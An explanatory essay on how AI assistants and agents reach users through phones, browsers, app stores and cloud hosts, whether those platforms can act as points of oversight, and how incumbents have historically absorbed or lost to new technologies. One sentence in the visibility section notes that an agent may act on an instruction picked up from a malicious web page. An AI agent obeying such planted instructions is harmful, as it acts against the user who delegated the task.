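# How frontier AI reaches users through established platforms, and whether those platforms can serve as points of oversight

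## How AI reaches users and what makes a point of oversight

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, reaches many people through products they already used, such as a phone's operating system, a browser or a messaging app. These products are platforms, a term that also covers app stores, marketplaces and anything else through which other firms reach users. The companies that own them are incumbents, firms that already held a strong position in a market before the new technology arrived. Because a handful of companies run the largest platforms, a government that wants to supervise AI may find it easier to deal with them than with every developer and every user. Whether that works depends on what the company running a platform can see and do when someone asks an AI for something.

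An AI assistant is a product that answers requests in conversation and may also carry out tasks. An AI agent takes actions in software on the user's behalf, over several steps. The same product is often both. Google's Gemini acts as an assistant when it estimates a taxi fare to the airport, and as an agent when it opens the taxi app and orders the car.

### One request, from the phone to the model and back

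Suppose someone with a recent Android phone holds down the power button and says "book me a taxi". The button opens the Gemini assistant because Gemini is the default, meaning the service a device or program uses unless the user changes the setting.

The assistant then needs context, such as the user's location or an address in the message on the screen. The request and its context go to a model, either a small one on the phone or a much larger one in a data centre. The model returns an instruction to run a function or tap part of the screen. Software on the phone carries it out and sends back the result, and the exchange repeats until the car is on its way.

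Google's *The Intelligent OS*, a February 2026 post for app developers, describes two ways for an agent to act inside an app. With AppFunctions, the app's developer writes functions and describes them in ordinary language, and an assistant can find and run them on the device. Android Authority, a news site, gives the example of Uber exposing its ride-booking steps so that an assistant can book directly. With screen automation, the assistant uses the app's buttons and menus as a person would, and the developer doesn't have to do anything. Google first tested screen automation in beta with selected food delivery, grocery and rideshare apps in the United States and Korea. The user can watch the task or take over, and Google designed Gemini to alert the user before a purchase. By May, Google (2026) was extending task automation to watches, cars and smart glasses.

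Finally, the taxi company's servers receive a booking under the user's account, find a driver and charge the card. By then, companies at five layers have helped handle the request or put the software on the phone.

| Layer | Examples | What it can observe | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | The request, the context that comes with it, each instruction the model returns | An answer, or an account |
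| Cloud host | Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services | Which customer uses how much computing, and when; usually not the conversations | Computing power |
| Operating system or browser | Android, iOS, Windows, Chrome | Which programs run, which permissions and functions they use, often the screen itself | Permissions, background running, access to other apps |
| App store | Google Play, Apple's App Store | The app its developer submits, and who the developer is; not individual requests | A listing, or an update |
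| App or website acted on | Uber, a local taxi firm's site | The account, the pick-up address, the payment, sometimes signs of automation | A login, a booking, future access |

With Gemini on Android, Google develops the model, hosts it in the cloud, makes the operating system and owns the main app store. ChatGPT on an iPhone divides these roles among OpenAI, its cloud suppliers and Apple. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may not see how it is used, because it runs on someone else's machine.

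The taxi company's own ability to refuse an agent depends on the method the agent uses. The company can decline to write an AppFunction. Screen automation works without the company's cooperation, so a company that objects has to detect the agent and block it. If the agent works through a website, the site's cloud security provider may block it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that existing terms of service, laws and practices leave platforms and these providers almost unlimited discretion to keep agents out.

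Rival assistants on Android phones are at a disadvantage to Gemini. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google has kept many of the key features, including voice activation and the ability to act in other apps, almost exclusively for Gemini. Rivals therefore lack interoperability, the ability to use the same system features as the platform owner's product. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires gatekeepers to provide it. Gatekeepers are large platform companies that the Commission has designated for special obligations to keep their platforms open and fair to competitors.

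### Making one company answer for another

The word gatekeeper has an older meaning in law. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for wrongs they did not commit but could have prevented. Kraakman's gatekeepers are private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who will not sign a fraudulent company's books. The DMA treats control over access as a danger to competitors, whereas Kraakman's gatekeepers are useful because they have that control.

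Kraakman set four conditions for imposing the duty, and *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) later applied them to the internet. For example, someone might use agents to send thousands of false bookings to a competing taxi firm. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must fail to deter it, perhaps because nobody can find the culprit. Second, the platform must lack sufficient reasons of its own to step in. Third, it must be able and willing to prevent the bookings reliably, whatever the culprit wants and whatever other platforms the culprit could use. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce the platform to detect the bookings at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, in this case ordinary customers whose agents the same filter blocks.

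In Kraakman's terms, as Zittrain summarises them, a gatekeeper can act as a whistleblower, who alerts the authorities; a bouncer, who turns away parties who look bad on some simple measure; or a chaperone, who uses a long relationship to monitor and influence what a client does. An app store that rejects an app is mostly a bouncer. A model developer that follows a conversation from step to step could be a chaperone, which is a much more demanding role.

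One weakness of accountants and lawyers as gatekeepers is that the companies they watch also pay them. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists this dependence among the known flaws of the approach, along with the temptation to avoid liability instead of preventing wrongdoing.

*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how American agencies had begun to order the largest companies in technology, banking, oil and pharmaceuticals to police the businesses around them. Van Loo calls such a company an enforcer-firm. This arrangement reverses the dependence, because the enforcer-firm is usually the client of the businesses it watches, or controls something they need, so they have reason to take its threat to leave seriously. It also knows more about them than an agency would, and it has the staff to watch them. Goldman Sachs employed about 950 people in compliance in 2016,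 while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had 416 people in the group that examined Goldman Sachs and many other large banks.

The results in Van Loo's own cases are mixed. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closed an investigation of Facebook with a privacy order, and one of its concerns was how the company checked the security practices of outside firms. Facebook reported what looked like an extensive programme of questionnaires and audits, but Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, still obtained the data of millions of users. Enforcement can also be for show, as in another FTC case where a company sent written reprimands to a misbehaving telemarketer and privately explained that it did so "so nobody can say that I never told them lol". Van Loo considers the enforcer-firm too new and too little studied for strong conclusions, and suggests that for many small firms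 the realistic alternative may be no direct oversight.

Regulating a platform is different from regulating other firms through it. The Commission regulates Google's own conduct when it orders the company to open Android features to rival assistants. The FTC regulates app developers through Facebook when it expects Facebook to check on them. A government can regulate firms directly and through another company at the same time. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, American authorities pursued the drilling contractor Transocean directly and also required BP, which had hired Transocean, to audit its contractors.

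For AI on phones, the two kinds of duty can conflict, since any safety check that Google places on a rival assistant also burdens a competitor. Google opposed the Android order on safety grounds. According to Android Authority, it warned that giving outside apps deep system permissions would bypass hardware guardrails. The warning may be right, but Google has a commercial reason to give it either way. The Commission allowed objective, non-discriminatory conditions on the most sensitive features, with assistants certified if they meet them. Van Loo saw a related risk that agencies that enforce the law through large companies may come to prefer industries with large companies in them.

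### Four tests for an oversight point

An oversight point, or chokepoint, is a place in the path from model to user where someone can observe AI use, set conditions on it or stop it. Every layer in the taxi request is a candidate. The four tests of coverage, power to act, visibility and accountability help distinguish useful oversight points from nominal ones. The first three follow from Kraakman's conditions, because reliable prevention requires both coverage and power to act, and detection at reasonable cost requires visibility. Accountability matters because a private company is doing the preventing.

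Coverage is the share of the relevant AI use that passes through the point of oversight. According to the Commission, about 60% of European mobile users have Google Android devices. Oversight through Android would still miss iPhones, laptops, and any agent that runs on a distant server and contacts the taxi company without going through anybody's phone. Van Loo's history of the New York Stock Exchange shows that even a prominent institution can have low coverage. In the early 1900s the exchange handled only a fraction of the trades even in New York, because most dealing went on in brokers' offices, coffee houses and the street. It became a gatekeeper only as reforms drew business onto exchanges, and federal law did not require every broker to register until 1983.

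Coverage can also shrink, as Zittrain saw with file sharing, when newer peer-to-peer software removed the central services that courts had been able to shut down. Agents may similarly reduce the coverage of phones and app stores. In *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability* (2024), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Friso Bostoen and Jan Krämer consider a future in which users reach digital services through an agent rather than a particular device, app or search engine. The best point of oversight would then be wherever the agent runs.

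The visibility test is whether the platform can tell what the agent is doing. Operating systems are good at recording that a program opened a network connection or read a file, but poor at recording why. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposal for a new layer of control software, points out that the kernel, the core of an operating system such as Linux or Windows, has no built-in representation of a process's purpose or the authority delegated to it. A call to a function named "book ride", with an address attached, is fairly easy to interpret. A series of taps is harder, and neither shows whether the user asked for the taxi or the agent picked up the instruction from a malicious web page.

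Monitoring only part of an activity can fail because the people being monitored may learn which part goes unchecked. Citibank reviewed recordings of some of the calls that a telemarketing firm made for it. Van Loo reports that the telemarketers knew which calls the bank would review and used their misleading script only on the others. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau still fined Citibank $35 million.

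The law can also discourage a platform from monitoring its users. Zittrain compares two American defamation cases. CompuServe escaped liability in 1991 because the court believed, wrongly, that it could not screen what its users uploaded. Prodigy did screen its message boards, and for that reason a court in 1995 held it to the stricter liability of a publisher. Congress changed the rule the next year, but any rules for AI agents that penalise platforms only for what they knew about would create the same incentive to know less.

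A platform that detects a harmful agent also needs the power to act on it. Van Loo's enforcer-firms can mostly only stop doing business with an offender, which matters less when the offender has plenty of other customers. Platforms have more targeted controls. An operating system can withhold a single permission, suspend a program, ask the user to confirm a step, or send an update that changes how every agent on the system behaves. Small design choices determine whether these controls work. Amazon's app store for a time let customers make in-app purchases without further approval, and later required a password only for purchases over $20, so children playing games kept running up large bills through smaller purchases. Outside developers made the apps, set the prices and kept 70% of the money, but the FTC held Amazon responsible, and a federal court agreed that the store's notice about in-app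 purchases was not conspicuous enough. A phone that requires the user's approval before an agent pays for a taxi has the same kind of control, and its designers also have to decide where to set the threshold.

Accountability is about who decides, under what rules and with what right of appeal. When an American agency bans something, the affected business can usually invoke procedural law and go to court, and the public can request documents. Van Loo notes that the statutes behind those rights don't bind private enforcers, and that courts seldom treat private companies as arms of the state. Customers could leave in protest, but few change their bank or social network over how it treats third parties. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, adds that the traditional theory covers only the misconduct of the people a gatekeeper controls and largely leaves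 out their rights, including free expression.

Van Loo's remedy is to have an agency monitor the enforcer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that credit reporting companies were not monitoring the firms that supplied their data, told the industry so, and two years later reported that the companies' procedures had improved. This kind of oversight requires the agency to know whom to examine. Even researchers who study AI agents full time lack basic facts about them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, starts by observing that nobody had a clear answer to who is developing the most impactful ones.

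### The two claims

Supporters of oversight through platforms argue that a regulator can protect very large numbers of people by placing duties on a few companies. These companies control most of the permissions, access to other apps and ways to reach users that an agent needs, and they have the staff and technical means to stop a harmful agent quickly.

Critics respond that the concentration is itself the hazard. When most agents depend on the same few platforms, one fault can affect all of their users at once (a correlated failure). A company that can block a dangerous agent can also block a competitor, or an app that a government dislikes, and outsiders can do little to check its reasons.

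## When established firms absorbed new technologies and when they lost to them

Supporters and critics of oversight through platforms both assume that the companies behind today's phones, browsers and app stores will still control access to users as AI develops. Incumbents have lost such control before. Kodak dominated photographic film but failed to move to digital cameras. IBM, by contrast, had built its business on large computers and entered the personal computer market years after several smaller firms, but soon led it. An incumbent like IBM absorbs a new technology when it keeps or wins the customers, regardless of who invented the technology.

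Researchers disagree about how often established firms absorb new technologies and why. Four explanations have shaped the debate, and they lead to different expectations for AI.

### Owning what the inventor needs

In 1973 the British music and electronics company EMI introduced the CAT scanner, its own invention, in the United States. Within six years it had lost the lead in the market, and by the eighth year it had left the business. Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, attributes the failure to EMI's inability to supply the training and servicing that hospitals needed for a machine far more complex than their ordinary equipment. General Electric (GE) and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and once the scanner was on sale they could work out how it functioned and build their own. Technicare had overtaken EMI by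 1978, and GE soon overtook Technicare. The collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover in 1979, the same year that its employee Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention.

Teece uses the term "complementary assets" for things like distribution, service and brand, which a firm needs to profit from an invention but which are separate from it. They matter most when they are scarce and rivals can copy the invention. An inventor with a strong patent or a well-kept secret has time to build a sales force or find a partner. Without that protection, the owner of the scarce asset has the stronger bargaining position, and in an extreme case could take all of the profit. Platforms should therefore do well if several AI developers can supply models of similar quality. A developer whose model nobody can match has more bargaining power, because platforms need it and users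 may seek it out.

Teece argues that while firms are still trying out very different designs, access to factories and shops matters less than finding the design that customers will settle on. AI agents may still be at this stage. Companies offer them as chat apps, browser features, parts of an operating system and programs on remote servers, and it is too early to say which most people will end up using.

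IBM's success with the personal computer also came from complementary assets. The machine, introduced in 1981, had an ordinary design and mostly standard parts, but buyers trusted the IBM name and the company could get it into shops. IBM also published technical information, and by mid-1983 outside firms had made at least 3,000 hardware and software products for the machine. Other manufacturers then built compatible machines, and IBM lost its dominance. Teece still counts the PC as a success, since IBM must have earned an attractive return. But IBM became a weaker point of oversight for any government hoping to regulate computers through it, because control over the standard passed to Microsoft, which had supplied the operating system. A platform that relies on another company's AI model could lose control in the same way.

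The history of typesetting machines, which newspapers and publishers used to compose pages, offers a long test of Teece's idea. In *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, Tripsas (1997) followed the industry from 1886 to 1990, as typesetting moved from molten metal to photography, then to cathode ray tubes and finally to lasers. These changes made much of the incumbents' engineering knowledge obsolete. Tripsas compared the companies' investment, technical ability and complementary assets, and concluded that specialised complementary assets did a great deal to protect incumbents. Predictions based only on who invested most or built the best machine would have been wrong about how incumbents fared.

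*The Other Disruption* (Gans, 2016) describes how fonts helped Mergenthaler Linotype, one of three companies that dominated hot-metal typesetting, survive the move to photographic machines. A newspaper's look depended on its typeface, and a customer who wanted Helvetica had to buy it from Mergenthaler. The company took ten years to bring out its first photographic machine and still remained a leading firm. Fonts alone can't explain this, because the other two companies owned fonts as well. Intertype reached the market first, but it added the new technology to its existing machines. Mergenthaler used the time its fonts gave it to hire people who understood photography and design a new machine from scratch.

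Mergenthaler's fonts protected its machine business only as long as customers had to buy the two together. After typesetting became fully digital, customers could buy fonts separately, and Mergenthaler stopped making machines. A phone company's control over messages, contacts and payments may protect its own assistant in the same way, until a law or technical standard gives rival assistants the same access.

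### Skills that stop being useful

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson argued in 1986 that established firms should lead when a new technology builds on an industry's existing skills, and newcomers should lead when it makes those skills useless. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, evidence from three industries supported their hypotheses, although that is a small sample. The skills a technology destroys are also much easier to identify afterward than to predict.

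The same technology can help one set of incumbents and hurt another. Airlines could fly jets with the routes, airports and customers they already had. Established aircraft makers knew they would have to learn about jet engines but did not see how much the engine would change the design of the rest of the plane. Partly as a result, Boeing became the leading manufacturer. AI has a similarly uneven effect on platform companies. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Most phone makers had no comparable research to build on.

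The aircraft example comes from *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990), which examines why good companies also fail at changes that look small. The paper distinguishes knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how they fit together. For a maker of ceiling fans, central air conditioning is an obvious threat because the company knows nothing about compressors and refrigerants. A portable fan looks harmless because it also has a blade, a motor and a control system. But putting the motor and blade in a small housing changes how they affect each other, and a company with separate blade and motor groups may have nobody whose job is to notice that change. Its engineers have learned over the years whom to talk to and which information to ignore, and those habits suit the old product.

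Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They collected research costs and sales for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic optical technology barely changed in that time, but the arrangement of the parts changed four times.

| Generation of machine | Leading firm and its share of sales | That firm's share in the next generation |
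|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | None listed |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | 21% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | 10% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | 12% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | Still in its early years in 1986 |

In nearly every case the leading firm had invested heavily in the next generation. Kasper Instruments, which had about half of the contact aligner market in 1973, introduced the first machine with proximity capability. A contact aligner presses the mask carrying the pattern against the wafer, while a proximity aligner holds it a tiny distance away. The mechanism that sets the gap therefore has to be much more accurate, but Kasper only slightly modified its old one. When customers complained about accuracy, the company blamed the customers' processing errors, which had usually been the cause with contact aligners.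 Its engineers then examined Canon's much better proximity aligner and declared it a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981, after several other problems, including rapid changes of management.

Platform companies could make Kasper's mistake with agents by treating an agent as one more app, or as a chatbot with a few extra functions. An agent that books a taxi depends on how the screen, the permissions, the other apps and the payment system work together, and designers built all of these for a person using a touchscreen. A company can therefore have excellent teams for each part and still produce a poor agent.

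### Disruption from below

Clayton Christensen's explanation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) is the best known of the four. In Danneels's (2004) summary, a disruptive technology at first performs worse than the established one for mainstream customers but eventually displaces it, and the new firms that backed it displace the incumbents. Christensen thought that well-run companies were especially vulnerable because they listen to their best customers, who don't want the inferior product. By the time it is good enough for those customers, the newcomers are far ahead.

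Christensen developed the theory from hard disk drives. In 1981 a new 5.25-inch drive held about 10 megabytes, compared with 60 for an 8-inch drive, and cost four times as much per megabyte. Minicomputer makers had no use for it, so their drive suppliers paid it little attention. But it suited the new desktop computers because it was small and each drive cost less. Of the 17 firms that made disk drives in 1976, all but IBM had failed or been sold by 1995. Another 129 firms entered the industry during those years, and 109 of them also failed.

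Critics have questioned both Christensen's history and his theory's use for prediction. Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory* recounts how the historian Jill Lepore checked his case studies for *The New Yorker* in 2014 and found them weak on several points. She noted that Seagate was late to the 3.5-inch drive, yet was the largest company in the industry the year Christensen's book came out. Christensen also warned drive makers that they were putting themselves at risk by ignoring 1.8-inch drives. An executive at one of them publicly disagreed and was proved right when larger drives continued to dominate and manufacturers eventually stopped making the 1.8-inch ones.

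The most direct check is *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, which Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2015. They took 77 cases from Christensen's first book and its sequel, written with Michael Raynor, and asked at least one expert on each case whether it had the four features the theory requires. In 24 cases, the experts doubted that the incumbents had been steadily improving their products. In 60, they thought the incumbents' products had not gone beyond what customers needed. In 30, they thought the incumbents had lacked the ability to respond, so better management would not have saved them, and in 29 they thought the new technology had not displaced the incumbents. Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four features.

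The 9% figure can mislead because a case fails the test if it lacks any one of the features, and most lacked the second. Incumbents floundered in about 62% of the cases. But Christensen and Raynor had picked these cases as good illustrations of the theory, so 62% probably overstates how often such technologies defeat incumbents in general. In *Disruptive Innovation* (2018), Christensen, McDonald and colleagues respond to the wider debate by saying that people often misunderstand the theory's core concepts.

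In AI, the products that best fit Christensen's theory are cheap models that are too weak for the leading companies' best customers but good enough for everyone else. The history of speech recognition suggests what could happen to the firms that sell them. Gans, Matt Marx and David Hsu studied more than fifty years of start-ups in that industry and found that newcomers introduced most of the technologies fitting Christensen's definition, then usually sold themselves to incumbents or cooperated with them. Vlingo, for example, released a mobile app in 2010 that let people speak naturally instead of choosing from set phrases. The app was less accurate than older software at first, but Vlingo used it to prove to phone companies that consumers wanted the technology. Nuance, the largest speech-recognition company, agreed to buy Vlingo in 2011.

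### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose their cases. Henderson and Clark studied an industry in which the leader changed repeatedly. In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) tried to avoid hand-picking cases by starting with every category of consumer durable and office product that had sold more than a million units in 1994. In these 49 categories they identified 93 important innovations since 1850 and found reliable information on 64. Three experts rated each of the 64 on how different its core technology was and how much more it offered customers, and 53 scored high enough on both to count as radical.

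In Chandy and Tellis's sample, incumbents introduced 47% of the radical innovations and newcomers 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Newcomers introduced 73% before the Second World War, and incumbents 74% after it. This is good evidence against the view that established firms hardly ever introduce radical products. It is weaker evidence about who wins afterwards, because the sample records the first company to sell each product, so EMI would count as the innovator in scanners even though GE took the market. The sample also leaves out categories that never became large.

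The definition of an incumbent matters as much. Chandy and Tellis define it as a firm that made or sold the previous generation of the same product. Other writers use the word more loosely. Gans describes Samsung as one of the newer entrants that could challenge the iPhone, because it was not locked into an existing way of making phones, but Samsung had been selling mobile phones since the late 1980s. If Samsung counts as an incumbent, the smartphone looks less like a defeat for established firms.

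Researchers also mean different things by success. Gans writes that Canon kept its market share through every wave of change in aligners, but in Henderson and Clark's figures its share fell from 67% of proximity aligners to 21% of scanning aligners and 9% of first-generation steppers. Unlike Kasper, Canon survived and kept selling new machines, but it lost the lead. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a study of anticancer drugs, also distinguishes success in research from success in sales. Earlier work had found that incumbents could do worse than newcomers in research and development while complementary assets helped them keep their market share.

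Oversight depends on who ends up between the user and the technology. A platform could fall behind in AI research and still give a regulator good coverage, as long as people reach other companies' models through it.

### Microsoft and the browser

In 1995 most people browsed the web with Navigator, a browser from a new company called Netscape. Microsoft was then the dominant supplier of operating systems for personal computers. Navigator threatened Microsoft because it ran on several operating systems. If developers wrote programs for the browser instead of for Windows, users would have less reason to buy Windows. According to Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, Microsoft recognised that the browser would be "the next key gate".

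Microsoft licensed browser code from Spyglass and released Internet Explorer in August 1995. It improved the program quickly, gave it away, and built it into Windows. Its contracts stopped computer makers from removing Internet Explorer, and it gave the internet provider AOL a place on the Windows desktop in return for promoting the browser to AOL's customers. Netscape had to stop charging businesses for its competing browser, Navigator, in early 1998. AOL bought Netscape the next year, and by 2002 Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market.

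Teece's explanation fits this case well, because Microsoft could copy the browser and controlled the desktop where nearly everyone would first encounter it. The case also supports Chandy's (2002) finding that dominant firms pursue a radical technology more aggressively when they expect it to make their existing products obsolete. Netscape's founders had talked freely about making Windows unimportant. Chandy advises smaller companies not to talk about obsolescence in public, because it may provoke a rich competitor to respond.

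The American government sued Microsoft in May 1998. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems, but overturned an order to split the company in two. The settlement that followed allowed computer makers to hide Internet Explorer and promote other browsers, and required Microsoft to share some technical information. This came too late to help Netscape. The case may have helped later challengers, because Microsoft had to be more careful about using Windows against Firefox, Google's search engine and later Chrome. Nobody can say how Microsoft would have behaved without the case, and Internet Explorer also declined because Microsoft neglected it after beating Netscape.

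### Microsoft in phones

Microsoft was selling smartphone software several years before Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and it had money, developers and close relationships with business customers. But its system, Windows Mobile, was modeled on a desktop computer, with small menus that people tapped with a stylus. Microsoft did not release a proper replacement, Windows Phone, until late 2010, and programs written for Windows Mobile did not run on it.

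By then developers were already writing apps for Apple's and Google's systems. Users wanted phones with plenty of apps, and developers wrote apps for phones with plenty of users, so a late third system had little to offer either group. Microsoft also charged manufacturers a licence fee, while Google, which expected to earn money from advertising, charged none for Android. Windows Phone never rose much above 3% or 4% of worldwide sales. In 2014 Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business for about $7 billion, which brought it engineers and factories but not the apps it needed. It wrote off $7.6 billion the following year.

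BlackBerry, whose phones were popular with business users, failed for reasons closer to those Henderson and Clark described. Early iPhones had worse call quality and battery life than a BlackBerry, and no physical keyboard. BlackBerry added a touch screen and a better browser, but according to Gans, it could not compete without completely redesigning how it made phones. Christensen's theory fits this case less well, because the iPhone was an expensive product aimed at people who already had good phones. Christensen predicted in 2007 that it would not succeed.

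Bill Gates gave another explanation in 2019, when he said that most people would be using Windows on their phones if the antitrust case had not distracted Microsoft. The case took up much of senior management's attention, so it may have contributed, but it seems unlikely to have been the main cause. Microsoft worked on mobile software throughout the case, and its worst delays came years after the settlement. Gates also has a reason to prefer an explanation that blames the government.

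Windows remained dominant on personal computers, but people moved much of their computing to devices on which Microsoft controlled neither the operating system nor the app store. A regulator that had relied on Windows to supervise software could still have done so on PCs, but would have missed much of the software people used.

### Facebook's move to mobile

Facebook began as a website for desktop computers. Before selling shares to the public in 2012, it warned investors that more and more people were using it on phones, where it earned almost nothing. Its phone app was slow because it mostly displayed web pages inside an app.

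Facebook solved most of its problems on mobile by building its own software. It released a rewritten iPhone app in August 2012. It also began putting advertisements among the posts people saw on their phones, and by the last quarter of 2013, mobile brought in more than half of its advertising revenue. The company had to learn new engineering, but it already had the advertisers, and users had little reason to leave because their friends were there.

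Facebook also bought a possible rival. In April 2012 it agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, a photo-sharing app designed for phones that had about 30 million users and 13 employees. Public Knowledge argues that the purchase let it neutralise a competitor while Facebook was struggling with mobile, and Mark Zuckerberg had discussed that motive in emails before the deal. Facebook then gave Instagram computing infrastructure and a large advertising business. No one can know whether Instagram would have become a serious competitor on its own, and Facebook might have managed the move to mobile without it.

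The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and let it go ahead. It sued to undo the purchase in December 2020, when Instagram had more than a billion users. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the agency because it had not shown that Meta, Facebook's parent company, still had a monopoly. By then people were spending much of their time on TikTok and YouTube. The delay made the case harder to win, since the law required the agency to prove a current monopoly rather than one in 2012.

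Facebook kept its users, but on phones it had to follow rules set by Apple and Google. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. A company can absorb a new technology successfully and still become dependent on the platform its product runs on. The same may happen to AI developers whose assistants are popular but run on phones whose software another company controls.

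### Building, buying and bundling

Incumbents in these cases used different methods, and antitrust law affects each differently. Building a competing product is usually legal, even if it is a close copy. In 2013, Facebook offered $3 billion for the messaging app Snapchat. The founders refused, and Facebook eventually copied the app's most popular feature, posts that disappear after a day. But building takes time and skill, and an incumbent may have too little of both, as Microsoft did with Windows Phone.

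Buying a company is quicker. It is also the easiest route for an authority to stop, because the authority can review a deal before it closes. But the target may still be small, so nobody can be sure that it matters. Partnerships are harder for merger law to reach. Public Knowledge describes how OpenAI turned to Microsoft for the enormous computing power it needed. Microsoft gained access to leading AI models without taking over OpenAI.

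Bundling means supplying a new product with one that people already have. It works even for a product that is only about as good as its rivals, because most users don't bother to replace what is already there. An incumbent can also pay for a similar advantage. Google paid browser companies and phone makers to make its search engine the default. In the antitrust case over these contracts, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that generative AI had not changed the fundamentals of the search market. Nadella had an interest in the outcome, as Microsoft owns the competing search engine Bing.

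The court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Its 2025 remedies order banned exclusive contracts for search and the Gemini app, but let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for placement. The order came before any one company had won the market for AI assistants, whereas earlier antitrust action came too late to save Netscape and did not change the outcome for Instagram.

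### Conditions that favour absorption

None of the four theories predicts every case, and some of the conditions below are much easier to observe than others. Together they give a reasonable idea of what to look for.

- Rivals can copy the new technology. In AI, several developers would offer models that do everyday tasks about equally well, and a platform could change suppliers without losing users. A lasting lead for one developer would point the other way.

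- The incumbent owns something scarce that newcomers need, as Mergenthaler did with its fonts. People would mostly use the assistant that came with their phone, browser or office software, and separate apps would lose users once the built-in one was good enough. The condition fails if people choose an assistant by name and take it with them from one device to another.

- The new technology works with the incumbent's existing products and skills. Agents would carry out tasks through today's apps, permissions and payment systems. It would not hold if they worked best on distant servers. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) argue that when a new technology replaces incumbents' distribution and sales assets, their best option is to cooperate with each other against the newcomers. Alliances between large platforms could therefore be a sign of weakness.

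- The incumbent takes the threat seriously early on. It would put AI into its most profitable products even at the cost of existing income, for example by answering a question directly where it used to show a page of links and advertisements.

- It has a way to pay for the new product. Advertising, subscriptions or sales of devices would have to cover the cost of running the models for very large numbers of people, including those who pay nothing.

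- The law allows the incumbent to use its position. Courts and regulators would leave default settings, purchases and partnerships largely alone. If they do intervene, the thing to measure is whether people start using different assistants, because a rival can gain access to a phone's features and still attract few users.

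## Who reaches users in 2026, from ChatGPT to the new Siri

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without a phone, browser or app store of its own to promote it. By September 2026 the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. Google owned all three, and its Gemini app passed a billion monthly users a month later. A regulator needs OpenAI's cooperation more than Apple's or Google's if most people go straight to ChatGPT, but the older platforms become better points of oversight if more people use the assistant that came with their phone.

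### What the companies count

The ChatGPT figure comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a summary of its annual developer event. It refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include people who use only OpenAI's other products. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced the Gemini figure with its quarterly results. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, calculates that the app grew 54% from 650 million users a year earlier, but only about 5% in the last three months. Alphabet did not publish the app's daily users, paying subscribers or revenue.

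Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, had more than a billion monthly users by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. The totals published by Meta and Microsoft are older. Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across the company's apps. That October, Satya Nadella said Microsoft's Copilot assistants had more than 150 million monthly users, and AI features across all of Microsoft's products had 900 million.

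| Product | Company's figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week | September 2026 | Possibly other OpenAI products as well |
| Gemini | More than 1 billion a month | October 2026 | The Gemini app |
| AI Mode | More than 1 billion a month | July 2026 | Conversational search on Google |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month | May 2025 | Use inside Meta's apps, such as WhatsApp and Instagram |
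| Copilot | More than 150 million a month | October 2025 | Assistants for consumers and for work |

Someone who opens an assistant once a month counts toward its monthly total but only one of its weekly totals, so the weekly total is usually smaller than the monthly one and can't be larger. OpenAI must therefore have at least 1.2 billion monthly users, while Gemini's weekly total could be well under a billion. OpenAI's lead is probably bigger than the headline figures suggest.

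Built-in use is harder to compare because people may encounter the AI without asking for it. The audience-measurement company Comscore found that 39.4% of desktop Google searches in June 2026 produced an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's AI, up from 25.8% in July 2025 (Guaglione, 2026, *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*). People who read these summaries have used Google's AI but may never have opened Gemini.

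Counts of Meta AI's users differ widely. Comscore recorded only 1.3 million American mobile visitors to the assistant in December 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey two months later, 14% of American adults, equivalent to well over 30 million people, said they used Meta AI at least occasionally (*ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026). Comscore probably counted visits to Meta's separate app or website and missed people who used the assistant inside WhatsApp or Instagram.

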